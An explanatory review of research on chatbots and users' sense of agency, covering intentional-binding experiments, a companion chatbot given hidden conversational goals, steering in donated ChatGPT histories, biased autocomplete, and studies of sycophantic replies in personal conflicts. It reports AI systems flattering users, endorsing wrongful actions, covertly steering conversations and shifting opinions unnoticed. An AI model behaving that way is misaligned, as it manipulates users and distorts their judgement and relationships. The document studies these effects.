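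Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this in an experiment in 1999. A participant and an actor posing as another participant moved a computer cursor together, with their hands on a board fixed to a mouse. The participant wore headphones that played the names of objects on the screen. Participants rated stops on a scale from 0 for "I allowed the stop to happen" to 100 for having intended it, according to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*. When the actor left the participant free to stop the cursor, the average rating was only 56, so people were unsure of their own part even when it was real. When the actor forced a stop on an object that the participant had just heard named, participants tended to feel that they had intended the stop.

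Wegner and colleagues also cite a 2003 study of people helping someone else communicate. When the researchers told the helpers that the messages were not purely their own thoughts, the helpers often lost track of their own contributions and credited them to the person they were helping. This is the closest of these experiments to Ruth's case, because the helpers mistook their own ideas for another person's.

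### How far the comparison fits a chatbot

A chatbot can return a user's cue in a different form, much as a Ouija board gives players a message they have spelled out themselves. Ruth's hint about Tom came back as a general observation about repeated cancellations, and she didn't recognise it as her own. The resemblance is stronger when a reply depends more closely on such hints.

The mechanism is different, however. Ouija players don't notice that they are moving the pointer, whereas Ruth knew she had typed her message but missed how much the reply depended on it. People can make that mistake without any involuntary movement, so experiments on the ideomotor effect are not evidence that chatbot users make it.

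A chatbot also adds material of its own, such as the idea that Tom dislikes conflict, whereas every letter in a Ouija message comes from the players' hands. The dual-stance tests showed that the balance between the user's input and the chatbot's varies with the subject, while Ouija players can spell out any answer.

If a chatbot were only a Ouija board, showing Ruth that everything in the reply came from her would be enough to correct her mistake. Because it is more than that, she would also need to learn where the claim about Tom's character came from.

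### When a computer helps with the task

Experiments on computer assistance measure what happens to the sense of agency when a machine does part of the work. In Coyle's second experiment, people used a mouse to hit targets as quickly and accurately as they could, while software made the targets easier to hit by, in effect, giving them gravity. The help had four levels, from none to very obvious. Each hit caused a beep after a random delay, and participants estimated the delay.

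A moderate amount of help left people's sense of agency intact, but a high level reduced it, even though the computer had correctly worked out what they wanted. Coyle suggests there may be a tipping point, but says this needs further testing. Other researchers have reported similar results for automation in aviation.

Heavy assistance may not always have this effect. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014), Limerick, Coyle and Moore cite a study in which control over the details of a movement did not affect people's sense of agency once they controlled whether they reached their goal. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter similarly controls the letter's purpose but not each word. But Coyle's participants lost some of their sense of agency even though they were reaching their goal, so control over the goal may not be enough.

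The help in Coyle's experiment was also easy to see. Agreement is harder to notice as an influence, because the user still seems to be supplying the opinion. The finding therefore suggests that people may feel less in control when a chatbot openly takes over a task, but it gives no reason to expect the same when it agrees with them and adds to what they said.

### Giving a computer an instruction

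Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied people who told a computer what to do and then watched the result. They adapted an experiment on pairs of people by Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, *Action and perception in social contexts* (2014). In that experiment, as summarised in the review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a leader's key press produced a tone that signalled a follower to press another key, which could produce a second tone. The leader showed binding for the follower's key press, but neither person showed it for the final tone.

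In their first experiment, Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. They analysed data from 35 of the 36 people they recruited online. In each trial, the participant pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the trials, the participant pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated that direction. In the rest, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each trial, the participant estimated one of the three intervals.

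The second experiment analysed data from 47 of its 50 participants. It removed the beep, so the computer's voice responded directly to the key press, and replaced the square with a ghost that gained or lost 10 points depending on whether it moved left or right. Participants who could choose the direction chose the one that gained points 99 per cent of the time, so they were clearly trying to win. They also rated, from 0 to 4, how far they had caused the ghost to move. The table shows where each experiment found binding.

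| Interval | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | Binding | No beep |
| Beep or key press to the computer's voice | No binding | Binding |
| Computer's voice to movement on the screen | No binding (seemed longer) | No binding |

Participants therefore showed a feeling of agency over the computer's action only when the computer responded to them directly, and they never showed one over the final movement. Choosing the direction did not affect binding in either experiment.

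In the second experiment, participants who had chosen the ghost's direction mostly judged that they had caused it to move. Those who had pressed the space bar mostly judged that they had not, whether they gained or lost points. Having a choice therefore affected these judgments more than getting a good result did.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge that they caused an outcome when their instruction is specific and the outcome is meaningful. The experiments support the first condition better than the second. Only the game with points included the question about causing the movement, so there are no comparable ratings from a meaningless task.

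The evidence on feeling is also less secure than the evidence on judgement. In *Method matters* (2026), Silver, Tatler and colleagues tested two ways of measuring binding on the online platform that Didion's team used. Some participants estimated an interval in milliseconds, while others reproduced it by pressing a key twice. The two methods gave different and often opposite results, depending on the length of the interval. Silver and colleagues advise caution with online binding results from either method.

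Didion and colleagues' analysis of the estimates adds a further problem. Errors depend on the length of the interval, so the researchers fitted a line to predict error from length and analysed the remaining errors. In the second experiment, these averaged about −42 milliseconds for the interval before the computer's voice and +31 milliseconds for the one after it. If the researchers fitted a single line to all the estimates, as their description suggests, the remaining errors must average about zero overall, so if the average for one interval is negative, the other will almost certainly be positive. The difference between the intervals is still clear, but this makes the lack of any binding for the final movement less certain. The researchers do report that the raw errors followed a similar pattern, at least in the first experiment.

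The two intervals also differed in that the first ran from the participant's own key press to a sound, while the second ran from a sound to something visible. Since binding varies with the sense involved, this could account for some of the difference. A condition in which participants only watched the computer speak and the ghost move would have helped separate these explanations.

### From arrow keys to conversations

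None of these experiments used a language model, and the instructions were single key presses. Didion and colleagues are careful not to extend their results to personal agents or to tasks with serious consequences. Binding would also be hard to measure in a chatbot conversation because it concerns delays of a fraction of a second, whereas Ruth decided on the guest list after reading and thinking about a reply.

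The distinction between feeling and judgement still applies to chatbots, because it doesn't depend on the kind of machine. Users plausibly judge themselves responsible for a result when they have asked for something specific. Ruth named her friend and described her worry in her own words, so she has good reason to think she directed the conversation.

People's judgments about what they caused can depend on what others tell them. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people shared a simple task with a computer. Participants showed no binding, yet they judged themselves the cause when the experimenters told them they were. A chatbot that credits an idea to its user might have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test this.

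The largest gap is that neither experiment included a computer that follows a specific request and changes it at the same time, as a chatbot can. In the game, the computer either repeated the player's choice exactly or picked a direction at random when the player had made no choice, so players who judged that they had caused the ghost's movement were right.

The closest test so far of whether users notice being led is Yang's investment scenario, in which most people who received a letter that differed from their request sent it anyway. But the assistant followed a script, and some of those people may have noticed the change and approved of it. To find out whether users notice being led in real conversations, researchers have to ask them and compare their answers with what the chatbot wrote.

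## Do users feel led by a chatbot, and do they notice when they are?

Users often feel led when a chatbot keeps asking questions or changes the subject. They are more likely to miss influence that fits with what they are already doing, such as a suggested ending to their own sentence. Agreement may also escape notice for this reason, but many people recognise flattery. There is little evidence directly comparing agreement with questioning.

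### A month with a chatbot that had hidden goals

For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month in the summer of 2025. Participants had to complete only eight five-minute sessions, but on average they chatted for 3.4 hours and exchanged about 168 messages.

Participants knew that Day was an AI chatbot that imitated a person, but not that it had goals for each conversation. At the start of every session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro processed the participant's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, some memories to bring up, advice on how to talk to the person, and a list of goals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's replies with these notes in its input. For one participant, the goals included exploring where their feelings of guilt came from and how they affected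 their relationships.

Day also followed one of two strategies. Under the depth-seeking strategy, it was instructed to stay on a topic, ask probing questions and persist if the participant tried to deflect them. Under the topic-changing strategy, it was instructed to follow the participant's cues readily, get "bored" and switch subjects at random. Day used the depth-seeking strategy until 22 July, the topic-changing strategy until 22 August, and then the depth-seeking strategy again, so 18 of the 22 participants experienced both.

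Each participant then had a 40-minute interview in three stages. They first picked out notable moments from their own chat history, before learning anything about how Day worked. Next they read excerpts from other people's chats. Finally, the researchers showed them Day's notes about them and explained the two strategies. The interviews therefore captured participants' judgement of agency rather than their feeling of it.

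### What made people feel pushed

Eleven of the 22 participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of how it asked questions. One woman felt pushed by the rapid questions and said she needed time to relax. Another felt that she was only responding to Day, "who had more control". The topic-changing strategy also bothered people because it seemed to take over the conversation. One man complained that the subject changed every five answers. But four participants liked Day's initiative, including one who thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do.

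Day also seemed to have a will of its own when it resisted participants. When one man tried to drop a topic, it replied that it was "invested now", and he remembered this as one of the first times it seemed different from an ordinary tool. Another participant asked it to call her boyfriend her partner, but it kept using "boyfriend", saying that "partner" felt too formal.

People spoke differently about how Day adapted to them. Fifteen appreciated how it matched their tone, and thirteen became more confident and open when it remembered details about them, though one found the amount it remembered unsettling. These habits also influenced people, and one woman realised she had started using exclamation marks because Day did. But participants mostly described the matching as Day adapting to them, even when they were also adapting to it.

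One participant contrasted Day with ChatGPT. When she complained to ChatGPT about something, she said, it "just agrees with me and then I continue to spiral". Day had instead told her that it was more curious about something else, which changed her train of thought. This was why she said Day had a mind of its own. So she had noticed what agreement did to her, at least in hindsight, but a chatbot seemed to her to be leading when it changed the subject.

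### How people took back the lead

Participants found many ways to regain control. One answered Day's questions with questions of her own, "so that he would work for me, not me for him". Another started interviewing Day, and Day complied. A third gave it direct orders whenever he wanted a tool rather than a friend. Others switched languages or ended the session, in one case after only ten messages.

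These tactics did not always work. The woman who felt pushed tried to change the subject, but Day kept returning to law school. Short answers could also backfire, because Day had instructions to press anyone who seemed uninterested. One participant who felt uncomfortable gave brief replies, so Day changed topics, which made her more uncomfortable.

One man said he never felt out of control, because he could usually work out which earlier message Day was drawing on. His explanation was sensible, but like everyone else, he did not yet know about the hidden goals. Someone who understands part of how a chatbot works can feel in control without knowing what is directing the conversation.

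### What disclosure changed

According to Yun and colleagues, the disclosure changed how all 22 participants saw Day's intentions. One had not known that Day had goals and said this "broadens everything". The woman who had felt pushed now called Day the mastermind of their conversation. Another participant compared the notes to the workings of a vacuum cleaner, which nobody needs to understand to vacuum. The man who had never felt out of control approved of the design because it kept Day from being dull, but he would have preferred not to know about it because he would now keep looking for hooks.

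Eleven participants became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but the topic-changing version never went deep with anyone. This participant had overestimated their influence on the chatbot, and so felt more in control than they were. Three people laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour to try to influence Day.

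Even so, sixteen credited Day with adapting to them, and people kept saying that it "wanted" depth or "decided" to move on. They were partly right, since Day's replies did depend on what they wrote, and its notes on them changed from session to session. But they mistakenly attributed particular moves to this adaptation when a fixed strategy had produced them.

The study is better evidence of what being led feels like than of how often it happens. Even in a random sample of 22 people, a result of one half would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. But the researchers recruited these participants through chains of acquaintances. Their average age was 24, and many were students or worked in technology. The eleven who never mentioned an agenda may also have sensed one, since the count comes from what people happened to say in an open-ended interview.

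The study also had no control group that used a chatbot without a hidden strategy. Because the strategy depended on the date, differences between the two versions could partly reflect how long people had been using Day.

The main limitation is that the researchers built Day to steer. They instructed it to have opinions, say when it was bored and claim to have a body, so it is not surprising that people described it as having a mind of its own. An ordinary chatbot that waits for a request and then agrees might produce few such reports, even if it influenced people just as much.

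### Following ChatGPT's suggestions

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, looked for steering in conversations people had for their own purposes. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries, who requested their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. Each participant had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The analysis covers about 756,000 turns (a user message and the reply to it) from January 2023 to October 2025.

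The researchers counted a reply as a steering attempt if it ended with a follow-up question or a request for more information. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the user's next message and gave the turn one of three labels:

- **Followed (18.3 per cent of turns):** the user accepted the proposal or gave the information.
- **Contradicted (24.6 per cent):** ChatGPT made an attempt but the user did not follow it.
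- **Neutral (57.1 per cent):** ChatGPT made no attempt.

Users therefore followed about 43 per cent of the attempts. "Contradicted" is a strong word for the rest, which include cases where users ignored an offer and asked their next question.

The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11 per cent before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50 per cent afterwards. Part of this increase could come from longer conversations, which offer more chances to follow a suggestion. If users followed a suggestion in 5 per cent of turns, for example, they would follow at least one in about 14 per cent of three-turn conversations and 46 per cent of twelve-turn conversations.

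Conversations with steering got longer after GPT-4o's release. Karnam and colleagues think successful steering may have lengthened them, but the causation could also run the other way. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because they also report a shift in the share of individual turns in which users followed a suggestion. GPT-4o's labels also contain errors, and were right for only 75 per cent of the turns that human annotators checked.

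### Does following a suggestion mean losing control?

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for a restaurant for her birthday dinner and it asks which part of town she has in mind. Her answer would count as successful steering, even though it only helps her get what she wanted. By contrast, when one of Yun and colleagues' participants took his girlfriend to a bookshop that Day had suggested, they counted the visit as both an exercise of his own agency and an effect of Day's suggestion.

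Their approach seems closer to the truth, because people often follow good suggestions from friends without losing control. Someone loses control if a suggestion leads them to do something they would reject on reflection, or if they could not easily have refused it. Karnam and colleagues found that users passed over more suggestions than they followed, which is some evidence that they could refuse. The researchers did not ask users whether they stood by the suggestions they accepted, so the figures don't show whether they would.

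The same measure can also miss steering. The chatbot's reply about Tom would count as neutral because it did not end with a question, even though it supplied the motive that helped Ruth make up her mind. Some of the 57.1 per cent of turns counted as neutral may likewise have influenced users.

Users followed ChatGPT's suggestions most often when they treated it as a companion. They followed a suggestion in 42.3 per cent of those conversations, compared with 34.4 per cent when they treated it as an assistant and 25.3 per cent when they treated it as an adviser. One possible reason is that people seeking advice often arrive with a question of their own, whereas a companion's question may simply keep a chat going.

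Users also disclosed personal information in about 60 per cent of conversations where they followed a suggestion, compared with about 40 per cent of those where they followed none of ChatGPT's attempts to steer them. This difference does not by itself show that steering makes users disclose more, because giving information that ChatGPT asked for counts as following a suggestion, which accounts for part of the link.

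A series of harmless offers could still add up to a large influence on what someone does. Ruth might accept a chatbot's offer to draft a message to Tom, then accept its offer to make the message firmer, and end up sending something she would never have written herself. To measure this effect, researchers could remove the chatbot's closing offers from a random half of conversations and compare what people did afterwards.

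### Bias that people pick up without realising

Users can see a chatbot's questions and offers, but people can also pick up a bias from a machine without seeing anything that looks like steering.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this with simple visual tasks, not chatbots. In the first task, 50 people saw sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time. When training answers are inconsistent, a network can match more of them by giving the more common answer more often. In an extreme test, the training answers were random, with 53 per cent of them "sad", and the network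 answered "sad" every time.

New participants then judged sets of faces, saw a second opinion on each, and could change their answer. The table shows how often they answered "sad" before seeing the second opinion, so it measures what they had learned from earlier rounds.

| Source of the second opinion | What participants were told | First block (%) | Last block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | It came from AI | 50.7 | 61.4 |
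| AI | It came from a person | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| People | It came from AI | 49.0 | 54.6 |
| People | It came from people | No significant change (average 51.5) | |

People became most biased when the opinion came from the network and was labelled as AI. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI and 11 per cent of disagreements with people.

A second task tested whether 120 participants knew how much an algorithm had influenced them. They estimated what percentage of dots on a screen was moving to the right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one that made random errors. Participants again gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points at the start to 2.7, while with the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0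 points to 13.5.

On standardised measures, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants said the accurate one had influenced them more. Perhaps people find it easier to acknowledge influence they approve of. A shift of two points on a 100-point scale is also hard to notice. Whether the effects were equal depends on how one compares an increase in bias with a reduction in error. The experiment shows that people underrated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's, but not that they were unaware of it.

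In the face experiment, as in a sycophantic loop, a machine exaggerated a slight human bias and passed it back to people. But the bias came from people other than the participant, and the machine's answers did not depend on what the participant said. Later studies, including Mehta's analysis of delusional conversations, have looked for feedback between one person and one chatbot.

### Suggestions inside the user's own sentence

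Auto-complete tools are closer to conversation because they add words to what the user is already writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely as unaided writers to take the assistant's side in their paragraph. The opinions they stated as their own also matched its position significantly more often.

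In March 2026, a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, with more than 2,500 participants in total. Participants wrote short essays on issues such as standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the autocomplete tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

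Afterwards, participants rated their position on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the tool's position than those who had not. Yet roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice that their thinking had changed. These findings may be connected, since people are likely to see a suggestion as balanced once they agree with it.

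One explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing an argument in their own name. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, which fits this explanation. But self-persuasion cannot be the full explanation, because views also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Seeing an argument while they were working out what to say may have been enough to change their views.

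These experiments are strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions without their noticing, but only indirect evidence about sycophancy. The tool argued for a position the researchers had chosen, whatever the writer thought, whereas a sycophantic chatbot starts from the user's view. In both cases, the machine's contribution looks like a continuation of the user's own thought, as the remark about Tom did to Ruth.

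### Do warnings make people notice?

Naaman's team tried warning people, but "nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. They tested a disclaimer like the one in ChatGPT that tells users to check important information. They also told participants, either before or after writing, that the tool was biased.

Other experiments have had more success. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people AI recommendations in a medical task, along with figures on how often the AI was wrong. When the researchers presented the figures as a risk of error instead of a level of accuracy, people followed fewer incorrect recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested how far a conversation with ChatGPT could talk people out of misconceptions. ChatGPT was less persuasive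 when people perceived it as politically biased, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

The difference may lie in what users have to watch for. A medical recommendation is clearly someone else's judgement, so a person who has heard about errors can stop and check it. Someone who suspects a chatbot of favouring the other party knows which way to correct for it. A suggested ending to a half-finished sentence is harder to question, because the thought already seems partly the writer's own. These studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

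If it is right, a general warning that chatbots flatter people probably would not have helped Ruth much. She might have discounted obvious praise, but the reply contained hardly any.

### Users who spot sycophancy, and some who like it

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found that many users notice sycophancy. They searched a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

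The easiest sign to spot was stock praise, such as an opening line that called an ordinary question beautiful or phenomenal. Some users ran tests. One proposed deliberately weak start-up ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of other chatbots, search engines or books, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed. Rewording the question is an informal version of the dual-stance test.

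Some users also saw closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as people-pleasing meant to keep them engaged. One person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything, supplied statistics on illnesses without question, and then made things worse by offering more.

Once they noticed, people tried various remedies. Many gave ChatGPT standing instructions to challenge them. One advised others to hide their opinion, for example by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning that bananas had made them feel unwell. Some switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

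Others learned to skip the compliments. That works for flattery, but not when agreement has affected the substance of the reply. If Ruth had skipped the sentence that called her worry reasonable, she would still have read that people who dislike conflict tend to withdraw.

Users can also notice flattery too late. One user had pursued a project with great confidence because of ChatGPT's praise. After learning how readily it praised people, the user lost all motivation, gave up the project and no longer knew what was real. The discovery removed the user's false confidence but did not help them judge the project soundly.

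Some people noticed the affirmation and were glad of it, including people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Some of them said it had helped them get through a crisis or recognise that they were being abused. One mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o's habit of telling people that seeking help took courage. Another user compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. These people used the chatbot for its affirmation, so they had no wish to take back control of the conversation.

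Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96 per cent of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46 per cent was negative. These figures come from counting emotional words, so they don't reliably show how many people welcome such behaviour. The data also cannot show how many users notice sycophancy, because the search found only people who were already writing about it. Someone like Ruth, who took the chatbot's agreement for a second opinion, would have had no reason to post.

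### Is agreement harder to feel than a question?

The evidence so far suggests the hypothesis that people feel steered when a chatbot asks questions or changes the topic, but not when it agrees with them. The interviews about Day support the first part and give some support to the second, since people mostly described tone-matching as a sign that Day was adapting to them. Yang's investment experiment points the same way, since participants did not see the assistant that quietly switched their letter as any more inclined to question them.

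However, the hypothesis does not hold as a general rule in either direction. Four of Day's users liked its initiative, and many people on Reddit complained that agreement had led them astray. In both cases, people's reactions depended on how well the chatbot's behaviour suited what they wanted at the time. For example, a question annoys someone who wants to rest but is welcome when they want to talk, and people who want comfort welcome agreement that would annoy someone seeking criticism of a business plan.

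An experiment by Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, fits this explanation. Participants chatted by text with a simulated character who had a disability, and an AI coach privately suggested to some of them what to say. One version of the coach suggested prejudiced remarks and another suggested inclusive ones. Both versions were steering participants, who often rejected the prejudiced suggestions as inappropriate but described the inclusive ones as help.

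The prejudiced coach even pushed people in the opposite direction. On a seven-point scale, participants rated whether a disabled person would see various prejudiced encounters as normal. These ratings fell by 0.75 points after the prejudiced coaching, compared with 0.18 for people without a coach. However, the coach's suggestions were plainly visible, so the experiment was more a test of whether people would accept steering than of whether they could detect it.

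A better hypothesis may be that people feel steered when a chatbot visibly gets in the way of something they want. Both parts seem to matter. Yang's switched letter went against what people had asked for, but not visibly. The auto-complete tool must have contradicted some writers' views, yet most people found it balanced. Agreement rarely gets in users' way, and they may even mistake it for objectivity, so it gives them less reason than a question does to look for influence.

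A direct test would randomly assign people to versions of the same chatbot that agree with them, question them or change the subject. Researchers would record participants' opinions before and after, then ask them who had led the conversation. They would also need to compare people whose opinions had moved by similar amounts. Otherwise, if users of the agreeable version reported less steering, researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had steered them less or they had failed to notice.

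## What does an agreeable chatbot do to people's judgement and sense of responsibility?

After discussing a conflict with a chatbot that takes their side, people are surer that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people whose chatbot criticises them. They also trust the agreeable chatbot more. Studies that compare against a neutral chatbot find small effects or none on similar measures, so the criticism probably accounts for part of the difference. The experiments measured what people believed, intended and liked, which is only indirect evidence about their sense of agency.

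### How often chatbots take the user's side

In the final version of their study, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of messages to eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all three of which now have successors. The main measure was how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected it.

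According to the abstract, the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a gap in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative difference and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as one. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of the replies that took a clear stance. The models' average was about 87 per cent, based on the counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The gap is therefore about 48 points, the figure in the published article's main text, and the models endorsed users 2.2 times as often as people did. If the 49 per cent were relative, the models' rate would be 58 per cent.

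Most replies took no clear stance, and the researchers left these out because human annotators could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality. Leaving them out affects the size of the gap between chatbots and people. Across all replies in the preprint's counts, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for people. The models explicitly rejected it only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for people. The difference in how often they objected was therefore at least as large as the difference in how often they approved.

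The second set contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. In one, the poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o commended the intention to clean up. The third set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear stance, they endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time, but there were no human replies for comparison.

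### Three experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. In one dilemma, someone announces a pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after their sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four cases, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the poster's behaviour.

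In the third experiment, 800 people each talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The conflict had to resemble one of four examples, such as hurting a sibling by not inviting them to a party, which is close to what Ruth did to Tom. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

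Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to improve matters, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a score for willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after agreement than after criticism. The scales had seven points, except the trust scales, which ran from 0 to 7.

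| Rating | First experiment (imagined) | Second experiment (imagined) | Third experiment (own conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.55 (43%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (28%) | −1.04 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
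| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The percentages are relative to the average rating after criticism. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about them. Half a point on a seven-point scale is still a noticeable change after one short conversation.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Neither changed how much agreement affected how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Participants who thought the adviser was an AI trusted it less and rated its reply lower, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

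One possible reason for the effect is that the agreeable replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. Ruth's chatbot, for example, never asked what the past month had been like for Tom.

Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, since people do not always do what they say they will. As a partial check, the researchers analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement. However, participants did not send these messages, and in the imagined dilemmas the researchers also asked them to explain why they were right or wrong, so some may simply have repeated the verdict they had just read.

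### How much of the effect comes from criticism?

These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they can't show how much each affected people on its own. In the third experiment, agreement might have raised people's sense of being right by a full point, or criticism might have lowered it by as much. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval.

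The third experiment also lacked an independent verdict on who was right. The researchers decided in advance whether each version of the chatbot would side with the user, and they deliberately chose conflicts in which either side might have a point. Some people who heard criticism may have ended up blaming themselves too much. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of distorted judgement, because the agreeable replies contradicted a human consensus, though only among Reddit readers.

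The agreeable chatbot was closer to ordinary products than the critical one. When the researchers gave the same conversation histories to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users about as often as the agreeable version did. The chatbots were less realistic in that neither version could suggest an action unless the user asked about one. An ordinary chatbot might have proposed a phone call to Tom, for example, which could have made a repair more likely.

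*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 paper led by Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford, compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers had GPT-4o draft a reply, then removed any validation in a second step. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or make them less likely to take that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

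This does not contradict Cheng's results, because people can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more. But it suggests that comparing an agreeable chatbot with a critical one overstates the effect of agreement itself. In a separate three-week study by Ibrahim's team, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot likewise felt more certain of their views than those who talked to a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to a neutral one.

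In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. In the first, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one that had no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

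Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, compared with a control group, validation made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and disagreement made them 2.28 points less extreme. Validation also increased people's certainty by 4.04 points. Without the control group, the experiment would have shown only a gap in extremity of almost 5 points between validation and disagreement, nearly half of which came from disagreement. The proportions may be quite different for personal conflicts.

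The third political experiment tested whether the facts a chatbot gave mattered more than its approval. When both chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeable one. When neither supplied facts, the difference disappeared. This fits the mathematical models in which a chatbot misleads people by choosing which facts to report. In Ruth's case, that would make the claim about people who dislike conflict riskier than the reassurance.

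The chatbot with no special instructions did not make political views significantly more extreme. That agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that ordinary chatbots bring people's decisions closer together. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, however, a default chatbot raised people's confidence in wrong answers. An ordinary chatbot may present both sides of a political issue but take the user's side in a quarrel, where it has only the user's account. No experiment has directly compared political issues with quarrels.

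### Support from a chatbot and from friends

The objection that these conversations were too brief applies to most of the experiments. Other advice also matters, since a friend may correct what a chatbot encourages. Ibrahim's team studied both issues in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total.

In the first study, 228 people said what kinds of support they would want for a personal problem. They wanted emotional support and reassurance about their own worth much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one received higher ratings for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and reassurance (by 0.73), but not for information. It therefore gave people more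 of the support they would rather get from someone close to them, without giving noticeably better advice.

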